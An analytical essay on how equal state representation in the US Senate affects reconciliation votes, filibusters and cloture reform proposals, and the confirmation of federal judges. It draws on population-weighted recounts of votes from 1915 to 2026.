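Earlier that year, Republicans had tried to repeal much of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that extended health insurance to millions of people. The last version failed in July by 49 votes to 51, after John McCain of Arizona, Lisa Murkowski of Alaska and Susan Collins of Maine voted with the Democrats (PBS, 2017). The 49 supporters represented 43.4 percent of the population, so equal representation brought repeal within one vote of passing the Senate but didn't change the result. If McCain had voted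 yes, the vice president could have broken the tie, and the bill would have passed with the support of senators representing 44.4 percent of the population.

Democrats used the same procedure in 2021 and 2022. Evans calculates that their 50 senators represented 56 percent of the population.

| Reconciliation vote | Yes–no | Population behind yes | Would population weights reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
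| Affordable Care Act repeal, July 2017 | 49–51 | 43.4% | No |
| Tax law, December 2017 | 51–48 | 43.7% | Yes |
| American Rescue Plan Act, March 2021 | 50–49 | About 56% | No |
| Inflation Reduction Act, August 2022 | 51–50 | About 56% | No |
| Tax and spending law, July 2025 | 51–50 | 44.1% | Yes |

Both laws that would have failed were Republican ones, because Republicans have lately won more of the smaller states.

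### Large and small states don't vote as blocs

When the states are ordered by population, the 2025 roll call does not appear to show small states outvoting large ones.

| States | Senators, yes–no | Population, yes–no |
|---|---|---|
| 10 smallest | 10–10 | 4.2 million–5.6 million |
| Next 15 | 19–11 | 28.1 million–17.1 million |
| Next 15 | 13–17 | 38.9 million–62.3 million |
| 10 largest | 8–12 | 79.2 million–105.6 million |

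Senators from the ten smallest states split evenly, so without their 20 votes the result would still have been a tie, 40 to 40. The advantage for the law's supporters came from somewhat larger states such as Nebraska and Oklahoma. Dorf on Law's *How Much of a Problem is the Senate?* (2018) described a similar pattern seven years earlier, with the tiniest states divided about equally between the parties and many "smallish but not tiny" ones strongly Republican.

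California affected the population totals more than any small state did. The law's opponents represented 40.3 million more people than its supporters did, and California alone has 39.4 million. Without California, opponents would have represented 151.3 million people and supporters 150.4 million. In the 2017 tax vote, leaving out California would have meant that the law's supporters represented slightly more people than its opponents did.

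Only three senators broke with their party in 2025, so party explains the vote far better than state size does. Gould and colleagues also see very little evidence that large and small states form opposing camps. Highway formulas are an exception because small states share a financial interest in them, but they have no such shared interest in the top income tax rate.

### Recounting 804 votes

Johnson and Miller (2023), in *The Conservative Policy Bias of US Senate Malapportionment*, recounted the 804 Senate votes from 1961 to 2019 that Congressional Quarterly, a publication that covers Congress, had picked as the most important of each year. These included votes on bills, amendments, nominations and treaties.

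Johnson and Miller's imaginary Senate still has 100 seats. Each state gets one, and the other 50 are divided by population, using the formula Congress uses for the House. Each real senator then casts half of their state's new votes. Using the 2010 census, their online appendix gives California ten seats and Louisiana one, so a California senator's vote counts as five and a Louisiana senator's as one-half.

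The recount reversed 138 results, or 17 percent. In 76 of these the proposal had passed, and in 62 it had failed. The rate ranged from 8 percent of key votes under Lyndon Johnson to 43 percent in Donald Trump's first three years, when many of the reversals concerned his appointments.

Congressional Quarterly had recorded the president's position on 94 of the reversed votes, which gives a rough idea of which party each reversal would have helped. The reversals moved the result toward the president's position in 23 of 33 cases under Democratic presidents and away from it in 55 of 61 under Republican presidents, so 78 of the 94 would have favored Democrats. That share rose from 21 of 32 before 1981 to 57 of 62 from 1981 on. The Democratic position gained most on abortion and gun control, about seven votes on the average bill, and almost nothing on disaster relief.

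Johnson and Miller's scheme doesn't seem very modest in recent Senates, although they call it modest because every small state keeps a seat. Their weights turn the 50–50 vote on Betsy DeVos, Trump's first education secretary, into a 44–56 defeat, close to the 44.4–55.6 result from weighting senators purely by population. States with about four million people help to explain this. Kentucky gets one seat for its 4.3 million residents, while California gets one for every 3.7 million, so Kentuckians have less weight than Californians.

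Evans objects that guaranteeing each state a seat may hide some of the effect, and prefers to count the votes in which the larger group of senators represented fewer people. Such votes make up 17.6 percent of key votes since 1945, close to Johnson and Miller's figure, but only 12 percent of all votes. The share is higher for key votes because they are closer than most, and equal representation rarely changes the result unless a vote is close.

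The result also depends on the period. In an unpublished 1990 study by Donald McCrone, whose method Johnson and Miller adapted, the outcome changed for 13 of 30 key votes from Ronald Reagan's first two years. In 1895, Samuel Moffett looked at the passage of 22 landmark measures and concluded that the advantage of small states had made little difference.

Most of these votes did not decide whether something became law. Johnson and Miller consider veto overrides cleaner evidence because, they argue, the House has already voted to override and one Senate vote decides the outcome. Under their weights, the Senate would have overridden three more vetoes, on arms sales to Saudi Arabia in 1986 and on Chinese student visas and civil rights in 1990. But of these three, the House had voted to override only the visa veto. A vetoed bill returns first to the chamber where it began, and the arms and civil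 rights measures began in the Senate, so the House never voted on those vetoes.

### What a recount leaves out

The House, where seats are allocated by population, also had to pass these laws. It accepted the Senate's version of the 2025 law by 218 votes to 214, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Vote Series III* (2025). House districts have roughly equal populations, so the members who voted yes represented about half the country, while the senators who voted yes represented 44 percent. Part of the difference arises because the House count groups people by district and the Senate count groups them by state. For example, the Senate count puts all 39 million Californians on the no side, although the state's nine Republican House members voted yes.

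Equal seats therefore removed a veto that a Senate weighted by population might have used, but they didn't force the law on an unwilling House. Gould and colleagues favor such a veto, partly because state legislatures often draw House districts to favor one party and partly because six-year terms make senators less sensitive to a single election. Those are reasonable grounds for a second check, but they don't establish that most Americans opposed this law, and neither count measures public opinion.

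A recount also assumes that senators would have voted the same way under different rules, which the repeal fight gives good reason to doubt. Two days before the final vote, seven Republicans helped defeat a bill that would have repealed much of the Affordable Care Act after a two-year delay. As Mukherjee (2017) noted in *6 of the 7 Republicans Who Sunk the Latest GOP Health Care Bill*, six of them had supported a nearly identical bill when Barack Obama was president and certain to veto it. Some senators also voted for the final, narrower repeal hoping that the House would insist on a broader one, according to The Conversation's *Trump's Obamacare repeal attempt fails in US Senate*. These senators based their votes on what they expected to happen next, and different weights would have changed those expectations.

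Party leaders would have behaved differently too. In 2025 Republican leaders could lose three of their 53 senators and still pass the bill, and they lost three. If votes had been weighted by population, all 53 together would have had 46.6 percent, short of a majority. The leaders would have needed Democrats representing another 11.5 million people, for example one senator from Pennsylvania and one from Georgia. They seem more likely to have offered those senators a milder bill than to have given up on tax cuts altogether.

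The parties might also take different positions under a different system of representation. Dorf (2018), in *A Tentative Burkean Defense of Something Like the Senate*, expects each party to keep adjusting its positions to gain as much influence as the rules allow. If Republicans needed California's votes in the Senate, they would presumably try harder to win them.

### Decisive senators from small and large states

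Murkowski of Alaska had said she would vote against the 2025 law but changed her mind at the last minute, according to Raw Story's *Senate passes Trump's 'big beautiful bill'* (2025). Lord, Worcester and Richman (2025) list three other holdouts who eventually supported it: Rick Scott of Florida, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Josh Hawley of Missouri. Because the vote was tied, any one of the four could have defeated the bill. Murkowski's vote is therefore not a clear case of small-state power, since Scott's counted equally and Florida has 32 times as many people as Alaska, which has 737,000.

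The Republicans who opposed the bill to the end also came from states of different sizes. The University of Washington's *“Big, Beautiful Bill” Passes Senate* (2025) reports that Collins of Maine and Thom Tillis of North Carolina both cited Medicaid cuts and rural hospitals. North Carolina has eight times as many people as Maine.

The decisive senator is the one whose vote is hardest to win among those a majority needs. In 2009, Democrats needed all 60 of their votes for the health care bill, and the decisive senator was Ben Nelson of Nebraska, the most conservative of the 60. R-bloggers' *malapportionment in the U.S. Senate* (2009) calculates that the 60 represented 64 percent of the population. Nelson's power came from his views and the 60-vote rule, so a senator from a large state such as Texas with the same views would have had just as much.

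Equal representation makes the decisive senator more likely to come from a small state. The 25 smallest states elect half of the Senate and have 16 percent of the population. If senators' views were unrelated to the size of their states, the decisive senator would come from one of those states half of the time, compared with about one time in six if seats were allocated by population. Baker and Dinkin (1997), in *The Senate*, reach a similar conclusion from a model of voting power in Congress, in which small states have far more power to build coalitions than their populations would give them.

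Decisive senators make different kinds of demands. In March 2021, Joe Manchin of West Virginia joined Republicans to change the unemployment benefits in the American Rescue Plan. According to Evans, Democratic leaders then held the next vote open for nine hours while they persuaded Manchin to accept a smaller change. The compromise applied to unemployed people in every state. Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona, which has four times West Virginia's population, also sought a change in national policy. In return for supporting the Inflation Reduction Act, she got Democrats to drop a tax increase on investment fund managers.

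Evans also argues that the $15 minimum wage was dropped from the 2021 law mainly because states have equal seats, since the senators who voted to keep it represented most of the population. This is less convincing, because keeping it required 60 votes and all the Democrats together represented only 56 percent of the population. The proposal would have failed even with votes weighted by population.

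Murkowski won several provisions that benefited Alaska. The 2017 tax law opened part of the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge to oil drilling, which the state's politicians had sought for decades. The 2025 law allowed Alaska and Hawaii to request exemptions from new work requirements for food stamps, and raised the limit on expenses that Alaska Native whaling captains can deduct from $10,000 to $50,000. Marco Rubio of Florida also threatened to vote against the 2017 law, but the larger refundable child tax credit he won went to low-income families across the country.

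These are only a few well-known bargains, and the senators' own priorities probably explain much of the difference between them. Still, as with highway money, party leaders who need one more vote can much more easily afford a special benefit for Alaskans than one for Floridians.

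## Filibusters and the populations behind them

Unlike the 2025 tax law, most bills need 60 votes to end debate. Eidelson found that no filibuster from 1991 to 2010 came close to the limit critics warn about, in which senators representing 11 percent of the population block everyone else. In the most extreme case, senators representing 32 percent blocked an amendment to allow abortions at overseas military hospitals.

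### Eidelson's count of 173 filibusters

The Senate's rules don't define a filibuster, and a senator who wants more time to debate a bill can look just like one who wants to kill it. Eidelson therefore counted a filibuster whenever more than 50 but fewer than 60 senators voted for cloture, because a majority then wanted a final vote and a minority prevented it. He found 173 cases, counting only the first vote that met this test when the Senate voted repeatedly on the same question.

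On average, 54.5 senators voted for cloture, and they represented 54.9 percent of the population. Although the two numbers are close, equal state representation may have made a difference, because these figures average two quite different situations. The table pools Eidelson's figures by the party that controlled the Senate.

| Senate majority | Filibusters | Average votes for cloture | Average population behind cloture | Majoritarian filibusters |
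|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic (four Congresses) | 81 | 55.1 | 60% | 2 |
| Republican (five Congresses) | 83 | 54.0 | 50% | 57 |
| Changed hands (2001–02) | 9 | 54.4 | 61% | 0 |
| All | 173 | 54.5 | 55% | 59 |

In a majoritarian filibuster, the blocking senators represent more people than the senators they defeat. These filibusters made up 34 percent of the total, and almost all took place under Republican majorities. In the two under Democratic majorities, most Democrats were on the blocking side. The most lopsided case was over an energy amendment in April 2004, when 55 senators representing 43 percent of the population failed to end debate.

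The parties' roles were once reversed. In 1918 Senator Lawrence Sherman defended the filibuster by adding up the populations represented on each side of a shipping bill that failed in 1915. The 36 Democrats who supported it represented 37 million people, while the 31 senators who opposed it, nearly all Republicans, represented 41 million.

In 55 of Eidelson's cases, or 32 percent, the blocked side represented at least 60 percent of the population. These cases roughly indicate how much equal representation strengthens the filibuster. The blocked side would have won all 55 if senators' votes had been weighted by population and cloture had required 60 percent of the total. It would still have lost the other 118, where the three-fifths requirement alone was enough to block the measure. Equal representation can also help a majority end debate when 60 senators represent less than 60 percent of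 the population, but Eidelson's count leaves out successful cloture votes.

### Bills that never reach a vote

Failed cloture votes are an imperfect record of filibusters. Eidelson compared his cases with a list that the political scientist Lauren Bell compiled from newspaper reports. About 80 percent of Bell's filibusters corresponded to a cloture vote, but 45 percent of Eidelson's cases from the years both covered were missing from Bell's list. His method also misses most concessions that sponsors make before a successful cloture vote.

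Eidelson thinks one of the most important gaps in his data is the absence of bills with majority support that leaders never bring up. This could bias his results because a leader with 52 votes has less reason to bring up a bill than a leader with 58, and narrow majorities are more likely to represent a minority of the population. Some 78 percent of the majoritarian filibusters blocked 54 senators or fewer, compared with 38 percent of the others. Majoritarian filibusters may therefore be overrepresented among the missing cases. But leaders sometimes hold votes they expect to lose to put their opponents on record. Eidelson's 34 percent figure describes recorded votes, and the share for all the legislation that filibusters stop may be noticeably different.

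### The DREAM Act and background checks

The DREAM Act would have offered a path to citizenship to millions of immigrants who came to the United States as children. In December 2010, 55 senators voted to end debate on it and 41 voted against. Gould and colleagues calculate that the 55 represented just under 61 percent of the population. An attempt earlier that year had failed by 56 votes to 43, and the 56 represented 63 percent of the population.

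The House had already passed the bill that December and President Obama supported it, so the filibuster very probably prevented it from becoming law. Equal representation also mattered, but only narrowly, because the senators who supported the bill in December would have barely cleared a threshold of 60 percent of the population.

In April 2013, after the mass shooting at Sandy Hook elementary school, an amendment to expand background checks on gun buyers won a 54–46 majority in the Senate but fell short of the 60 votes it needed. The senators who supported it represented more than 62 percent of the population. The vote was less decisive than the one on the DREAM Act, because the Republican-controlled House would probably not have accepted the amendment.

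### How a filibuster changed the 1993 voter registration law

Senators can also use a filibuster to change a bill they can't block permanently. The National Voter Registration Act required states to let people register to vote when they applied for a driver's license. It also required registration at offices that handled public assistance and unemployment benefits, to reach poor people who didn't drive. On March 16, 1993, 59 senators representing 67 percent of the population voted for cloture, one short of the 60 needed.

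Cloture succeeded the next day, after supporters changed "shall" to "may" in the sentence about these offices, making that part of the bill optional. Senators representing a third of the country had won a significant concession on a bill that was about to pass.

The House and Senate still had to agree on one text, and their compromise undid much of what the filibustering senators had won. It made registration compulsory again at public assistance offices and at state-funded offices serving people with disabilities, leaving it optional only at unemployment offices. Eidelson uses the episode to show how much a filibustering minority can change a law, but it also shows that a chamber with seats based on population can reverse some of those changes.

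### The 2025 government shutdown

The federal government partly shut down from October 1 to November 12, 2025, because Congress had not agreed on a funding bill. The House had passed a Republican bill, but Senate Democrats blocked it. Fourteen votes failed before the Senate agreed to proceed, according to Ballotpedia's *Continuing Appropriations, Agriculture, Legislative Branch, Military Construction and Veterans Affairs*.

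In the first of these, on September 19, the bill received 44 votes, with eight senators absent. On September 30, with everyone present, it received 55, five short of the 60 it needed. Senators' positions then hardly changed. The vote was 54 to 45 on October 9, according to the U.S. Senate (2025), and 54 to 44 on November 4, according to Senate Democrats' *Wrap Up for Tuesday, November 4, 2025* (2025).

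On November 9 the Senate finally voted 60 to 40 to end debate on taking up the bill. Senate Daily Press Gallery's *Sunday, November 9, 2025* (2025) lists every senator who crossed party lines. The table uses July 2025 populations.

| Senators voting yes | Number | Population credited |
|---|---|---|
| All Republicans except Rand Paul of Kentucky | 52 | 156.7 million |
| Catherine Cortez Masto (Nevada), John Fetterman (Pennsylvania) and Angus King (Maine) | 3 | 8.9 million |
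| Total on September 30 | 55 | 165.6 million (49%) |
| Dick Durbin (Illinois), Maggie Hassan and Jeanne Shaheen (New Hampshire), Tim Kaine (Virginia) and Jacky Rosen (Nevada) | 5 | 13.9 million |
| Total on November 9 | 60 | 179.5 million (53%) |

The senators blocking the bill on September 30 represented 175.5 million people, about 10 million more than its supporters did, so this was a majoritarian filibuster. A Senate that allowed 55 senators to end debate could have passed the bill before the shutdown began. In November, five more senators voted yes, and the supporters then had 60 votes and represented a majority of the population. They would still have failed if cloture had required senators representing 60 percent of the population, so equal representation helped end this filibuster.

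A rival Democratic funding bill failed by 47 votes to 53, with all 53 Republicans voting no, according to the Congressional Record. The 47 supporters represented 182.1 million people and the 53 opponents 159.0 million. Weighting senators' votes by population would not have been enough to make the bill law, because Republicans controlled the House.

Democrats had demanded an extension of health insurance subsidies, but the bill that ended the shutdown did not include one. Senators representing 51 percent of the population therefore got less of what they wanted than senators representing 33 percent had gotten from the Senate in 1993. A filibuster's bargaining power depends on whether 41 senators stay united, regardless of how many people they represent.

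Democrats used the filibuster again in early 2026, in a dispute over immigration enforcement that shut down the Department of Homeland Security for 76 days. A cloture vote on March 25, during the shutdown, failed 54 to 46 (U.S. Senate). Democrats could not filibuster the immigration enforcement package that Republicans passed in June, because it went through reconciliation.

### From 47 Democrats to 44 Republicans

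The 47 Democrats and allied independents who can filibuster a bill in the 2025–26 Senate together represent 53 percent of the population. From January 2027, Republicans will hold 44 seats and will be the party that needs the filibuster. Democrats gained nine seats in November 2026, eight of them in Texas, Ohio, North Carolina, South Carolina, Iowa, Kansas, Mississippi and Maine, according to Raw Story's *This fix would force Trump into a suicidal move* (2026).

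Those eight losses reduce the Republicans' share of the population from 46.6 to 36.2 percent. The ninth lowers it to between 33 and 36 percent, depending on that state's population.

| | 47 Democrats, 2025–26 | 44 Republicans, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Population behind a party-line filibuster | 53% | 33–36% |
| Population behind the blocked majority | 47% | 64–67% |
| Majoritarian? | Yes | No |

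A party-line Republican filibuster in 2027 would rank with the ten most countermajoritarian filibusters that Eidelson found, in which the blocked side represented between 64 and 68 percent of the population. The 11 percent figure would still be far too low, because even in a bad year for Republicans, their senators include one from Texas and at least one from Florida.

The swing is larger than any shift in public opinion because the measure does not account for voters on the losing side. One Senate race in Texas moved 15.9 million people, almost 5 percent of the total, from one side to the other in this measure.

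### Proposals since the November election

The Senate had not changed the 60-vote rule by early December 2026. Mesa (2026), in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*, reports that Democrats kept Schumer as their leader on December 1 over Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who wanted to end the filibuster. Schumer has declined to commit to a position on ending the filibuster since the election. In January 2022 he led an attempt to weaken the rule for voting rights legislation, but Manchin and Sinema voted with the Republicans to defeat the change.

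Ending the filibuster would achieve little for Democrats before 2029. President Trump can veto their bills, and Independent Voter News points out that they are 11 votes short of the two-thirds needed to override him in the Senate. Filibusters will matter more for bills that both parties need to pass, such as government funding.

Outside the Beltway's *The 2028 Senate Map and the Filibuster* (2026) urges Democrats to abolish the filibuster, since they can reasonably expect to control both chambers for four years. The argument against this is that majorities change. During Trump's first term, Gray and Jenkins warned in *The Filibuster as a Majoritarian Check on Minority Tyranny* (2020) that without a filibuster, senators representing 40 to 45 percent of the population could pass laws as they wished. Their example was a Republican COVID-19 relief bill that failed in September 2020 despite a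 vote of 52 to 47 in its favor. Its supporters represented about 155 million people, and its opponents, including the absent Kamala Harris, about 172 million. That bill would have had trouble in the Democratic House anyway, but in 2025 and 2026 Republicans controlled both chambers. Trump pressed them to end the filibuster for an elections bill, and their Senate leader, John Thune, repeatedly said he lacked the votes. If they had ended it, 53 senators representing under 47 percent of the population could have passed any bill that the House accepted.

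The most detailed current proposal, released in October, is more modest. Its sponsors are Steve Daines, a Montana Republican who retires in January, and Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat. It would keep the 60-vote threshold for ending debate on a bill but abolish cloture votes on motions to take one up, according to Roll Call's *‘Save the Senate’?* (2026). Opponents would have one chance to block most bills instead of two. The plan would also cut debate after cloture from 30 hours to 12 and let some bipartisan bills pass by simple majority. The sponsors want a vote before Daines leaves, but they need 67 votes. The plan does not account for population, so a party-line minority representing a third of the country could still block a bill, as could one representing more than half.

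### A cloture rule that counts people

Gould and colleagues would replace the 60-vote threshold with two conditions. Debate would end only if a majority of all senators voted yes and those senators represented more people than the senators who did not. The population figures would come from the latest decennial census. A tie-breaking vote by the vice president would add nothing to the population total.

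Every senator would still have one vote on final passage. Small states could therefore still defeat a bill if their senators formed a majority, but large states could block one too. Gould and colleagues would also apply the rule to nominations and reconciliation bills, so it would have stopped the tax laws of 2017 and 2025.

Eidelson prefers lowering the cloture threshold, which would not require the Senate to count the people each senator represents. With a threshold of 55 votes, 46 of the 59 majoritarian filibusters in his data would still have succeeded, but only 43 of the 114 others. The table applies both ideas to the votes discussed above.

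| Vote | Yes–no | Population behind yes | 60 votes | 55 votes | Gould and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter registration, March 1993 | 59–41 | 67% | Blocked | Debate ends | Debate ends |
| Energy amendment, April 2004 | 55–43 | 43% | Blocked | Debate ends | Blocked |
| DREAM Act, December 2010 | 55–41 | 61% | Blocked | Debate ends | Debate ends |
| Background checks, April 2013 | 54–46 | 62% | Blocked | Blocked | Debate ends |
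| COVID-19 relief, September 2020 | 52–47 | 47% | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Government funding, September 30, 2025 | 55–45 | 49% | Blocked | Debate ends | Blocked |
| Government funding, November 9, 2025 | 60–40 | 53% | Debate ends | Debate ends | Debate ends |

The 55-vote threshold and the current rule each differ from the population standard in three of the seven cases. The proposal by Gould and colleagues matches the standard in all seven, but only because the proposal includes that standard.

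The proposal would also change whom leaders bargain with. On September 30, 2025, Republicans needed five more senators under the existing rule. Under the population condition, Durbin's vote alone would have been enough, because it would have added 6.4 million people to the total behind the bill. New Hampshire's two senators together would have added only 1.4 million, leaving the bill blocked. Leaders would have less reason to seek cheap votes from small-state senators, and the votes of large-state senators would become much more valuable.

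Even this example depends on which population figures the Senate uses. The calculation for Durbin uses 2025 estimates, but the proposed rule would use the 2020 census. The bill's supporters represented somewhat less of the country in the census figures, because Texas and Florida have grown quickly since then. Under the rule, the supporters would have needed another senator, such as Kaine, as well as Durbin.

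A population condition for cloture could conflict with the Seventeenth Amendment, which gives each senator one vote, and with Article V, which protects each state's equal suffrage in the Senate. Eidelson considered such a condition and dismissed it as a nonstarter that was also arguably unconstitutional. Gould and colleagues reply that the one-vote guarantee covers only final decisions. Senate committees already let only their own members vote on whether to send a bill to the full chamber. Gould and colleagues read Article V as limiting constitutional amendments rather than the Senate's own procedures, and they expect courts to stay out of the dispute.

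The committee comparison is helpful but inconclusive. A senator from Wyoming can sit on any committee, whereas the proposed rule would permanently give that senator less weight because of the state's population. The legal defense also depends on treating cloture as mere procedure, but the reason for changing the rule is that cloture now decides whether most bills pass.

A simple majority could adopt the proposed rule by reinterpreting the existing one, and a later majority could remove it the same way. Gould and colleagues suggest applying the population condition to votes on reinterpreting the rules as well. Senators who represented a minority of the population would then lack the formal power to restore simple-majority cloture, though Gould and colleagues admit that a determined majority might find a way around this.

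They also hope that moderates in the party with the small-state advantage would defend the rule, because it would push their party to compete for voters in large states. That seems optimistic. The 53 Republicans of 2025 could not have ended debate on anything without Democratic help, while the 56 Democrats of 2027 will easily meet both conditions when they vote together. Republicans would have good reason to see the rule as abolishing the filibuster only for Democrats, even though its wording is the same for both parties.

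Adopting a filibuster rule based on population would require Democrats from small states to vote to reduce their own states' influence. Vermont, Delaware, Rhode Island and Hawaii elect eight members of the Democratic caucus but have barely 1 percent of the population. Abolishing the filibuster outright would give their party nearly the same power in 2027 without reducing these senators' equal weight.

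## Confirmation of federal judges

Gould and colleagues would apply their population condition to judges as well as bills, and the nominations of three current Supreme Court justices would have failed it. They calculate that the senators who voted to end debate represented 46 percent of the population for Neil Gorsuch in 2017, 44 percent for Brett Kavanaugh in 2018, and 47 percent for Amy Coney Barrett in 2020.

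All three are minoritarian judges, meaning that the senators who voted against them represented more people, or had received more votes, than the senators who confirmed them. Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito are closer cases, and published calculations differ on both. Snopes' *Were Most Conservative Supreme Court Justices Appointed by Presidents Who Lost Popular Vote?* compares its own figures with those of GovTrack, which tracks votes in Congress.

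| Justice | Final vote | Population behind yes, Snopes | Population behind yes, GovTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarence Thomas, 1991 | 52–48 | 48.6% | 50% |
| Samuel Alito, 2006 | 58–42 | 49.8% | 52% |
| Neil Gorsuch, 2017 | 54–45 | 44% | 47% |
| Brett Kavanaugh, 2018 | 50–48 | 44% | 44% |
| Amy Coney Barrett, 2020 | 52–48 | 48% | 48% |

Much of the disagreement about Gorsuch comes from how sources count absent senators. GovTrack divides a state's population among only the senators who vote. Johnny Isakson of Georgia missed the final vote, so GovTrack credited all 10.4 million Georgians to the state's other senator, who voted yes. Crediting him with half of them lowers the yes votes' share of the population by 1.6 percentage points.

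Whether the senators who voted for Alito represented a majority of the population depends on the year of the population figures. Snopes used the 2000 census, but Texas, Georgia and Arizona, whose senators all voted for him, grew quickly over the next six years. A rough recount with 2006 populations gives his supporters a narrow majority of about 50.5 percent. GovTrack's figure is 52 percent, so growth explains only part of the gap between the Snopes and GovTrack figures.

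Snopes gives the same explanation for Thomas, since GovTrack used population estimates for 1991 rather than the 1990 census, but one year's growth is too small to account for the difference. The population was growing by about 1 percent a year, so even if every additional American had lived in a state whose senators voted yes, the share would have risen only from 48.6 to about 49 percent. The senators who voted for Thomas very probably represented slightly less than half of the country.

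### A count of 3,341 confirmations

Zoffer and Grewal (2020), in *The Counter-Majoritarian Difficulty of a Minoritarian Judiciary*, examined confirmations to the district courts, appeals courts and Supreme Court from March 1919, the first time all senators had been directly elected, to September 2020. They measured the population each senator represented and the votes each had received in their most recent election.

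The number of votes a senator receives depends on turnout, so a senator elected in a presidential year will usually have more votes than one elected by the same state in a midterm. The population measure seems the better guide to the effects of equal representation because it doesn't depend on the election calendar.

The Senate confirmed the judge by voice vote in 2,651 of the 3,341 cases, leaving no record of how each senator voted. Zoffer and Grewal treat these votes as unanimous. This is reasonable, because a fifth of the senators present can demand a roll call, and opponents who came close to winning would presumably have demanded one.

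| Period | Minoritarian judges confirmed, by population | Minoritarian judges confirmed, by votes received |
|---|---|---|
| 1919 to 2001 | 5 | 6 |
| George W. Bush, 2001–09 | 4 | 7 |
| Barack Obama, 2009–17 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump, to September 2020 | 44 | 60 |

In September 2020, 45 sitting judges had been confirmed by senators who represented a minority of the population, and 63 by senators who had received a minority of the votes. The 45 judges held roughly one in twenty of the country's approximately 870 lifetime judgeships.

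But minoritarian judges were far more common on the appeals courts. About 60 percent of Trump's appellate judges were minoritarian by either measure, compared with 7 percent of his district judges by population and 16 percent by votes. Appeals courts interpret the law for all the trial courts in their region, and the Supreme Court reviews few of their decisions. It decided only 57 argued cases by written opinion in its 2025–26 term, according to Supreme Court Report's *October Term 2025*.

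### Why the numbers rose after 2013

Zoffer and Grewal call the increase in minoritarian judges under Trump a direct consequence of the end of the 60-vote requirement. The Senate ended the requirement for lower-court judges in November 2013 and for the Supreme Court in 2017, during the fight over Gorsuch. In the 94 years before the 2013 change, the Senate confirmed 19 judges over more than 40 opposing votes, enough to sustain a filibuster. In the seven years after the change, it confirmed 78 judges over that level of opposition.

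The old rule could stop a nominee only if opponents were willing to use it, and they often weren't. Nobody filibustered Thomas, although 48 senators opposed him. Alito had 42 opponents, but only 25 senators voted to keep debate open on his nomination. More senators also came to oppose the other party's nominees routinely. If voice votes count as unanimous, the average judge received nearly 100 votes for most of the twentieth century, but only 69 in 2019. The three appellate judges confirmed in 2020 before late September averaged 51.7.

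Obama's presidency shows that these two changes were not enough on their own to produce minoritarian confirmations. After November 2013 his nominees also needed only a simple majority, and 28 of his judges received fewer than 60 votes. None was minoritarian, because the Democrats who confirmed them represented most of the population. According to Gould and colleagues, no Republican Senate majority between 2001 and 2021 represented most of the population.

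Only one judge nominated by a Democratic president, Lyonel Senter, has met Zoffer and Grewal's definition. The Senate confirmed him in 1979 by 43 votes to 25, and he probably met the definition only because 32 senators were absent.

### Close votes in 2025 and 2026

Trump has not filled a Supreme Court seat in his second term, but the Senate has confirmed many lower-court judges. The 53 Republicans in the 2025–26 Senate represent 46.6 percent of the population, so any judge confirmed on a party-line vote with everyone present is confirmed by senators who represent a minority of the population. The table covers three votes, using July 2025 populations.

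| Judge | Vote | Population behind yes | Population behind no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emil Bove, Third Circuit appeals court, July 2025 | 50–49 | 154 million (45%) | 183 million (54%) |
| Daniel Domenico, Tenth Circuit appeals court, November 2026 | 51–46 | 146 million (43%) | 180 million (53%) |
| Peter Mansfield, Louisiana district court, December 2026 | 56–43 | 167 million (49%) | 172 million (51%) |

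The Congressional Record's *Vote on Bove Nomination* (2025) lists two Republicans, Susan Collins of Maine and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, among those voting no. Bill Hagerty of Tennessee was absent but would have voted yes. His vote would have raised the supporters' share only to 46 percent.

Ashley Moody of Florida, Jim Risch of Idaho and Chris Murphy of Connecticut missed the vote on Domenico (Hense, 2026, *Judge Daniel Domenico Promoted to Tenth Circuit Court of Appeals*). His share is unusually low because of their absences, and Moody alone accounts for nearly 12 million people.

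Two other appellate votes were about as close. ARLnow's *U.S. Senate · PN466-4* records a 50 to 47 vote for Jennifer Mascott in October 2025, and its *U.S. Senate · PN999-6* records a 48 to 47 vote for Daniel Traynor in July 2026. If the opposing votes in each case came from the 47 members of the Democratic caucus, both judges are minoritarian.

Mansfield was confirmed by a margin of 13 votes, with the support of three Democrats. *3 Democrats vote to confirm Trump-appointed judge 1 month before term ends* (Stanton, 2026) identifies them as Dick Durbin of Illinois, Mazie Hirono of Hawaii and Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire. Together they added fewer than eight million people to the population represented by the yes votes, so Mansfield is still a minoritarian judge.

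A population rule would not necessarily have stopped Mansfield, because one more Democratic vote from a mid-sized state would have been enough to confirm him. Mark Warner of Virginia, for example, had voted two days earlier for Kyle Reardon, a district judge in Alaska. Hanson (2026), in *List of Democrats voting for Trump-appointed judge who dodged 2020 question*, counts Warner among the ten members of the Democratic caucus who supported Reardon in a 59–36 vote. For a nominee such as Mansfield, the recount mostly shows that Republicans did not need to seek another vote.

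Bove would have been much harder to confirm if senators' votes had been weighted by population. His opponents represented 29 million more people than his supporters did, and only California's two senators could each have closed that gap alone by switching sides.

### From confirmations to *Dobbs*

In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that had made abortion a constitutional right. Alito wrote the opinion, and Thomas, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh and Barrett joined it. All five are minoritarian judges when measured by the votes that the senators confirming them had received, and all except Alito are also minoritarian when measured by the population those senators represented.

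Chief Justice John Roberts would have upheld Mississippi's ban on most abortions after 15 weeks without overruling *Roe*. Snopes calculated that the senators who confirmed him in 2005 represented about 65 percent of the population.

Only five justices, the minimum needed, voted to overrule *Roe*, so a different justice in any one of those seats could have saved it. Six voted to uphold Mississippi's law, so one different vote would not have changed that result. The simplest version of the argument is that if senators' votes had been weighted by state population, the Senate would have rejected Gorsuch, Kavanaugh and Barrett, and the Court would not have overruled *Roe*.

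But if the Senate had defeated a nominee, Trump could have nominated someone else, who might or might not have voted to overrule *Roe*. In a similar case in 1987, the Senate rejected Robert Bork, a prominent critic of *Roe*, by 58 votes to 42, and President Reagan eventually filled the seat with Anthony Kennedy. Kennedy helped write the 1992 opinion that preserved *Roe*'s central holding, and Kavanaugh took his seat in 2018. If a population rule pushed Republicans to compete in large states, as Gould and colleagues expect, it might also lead to more moderate nominees.

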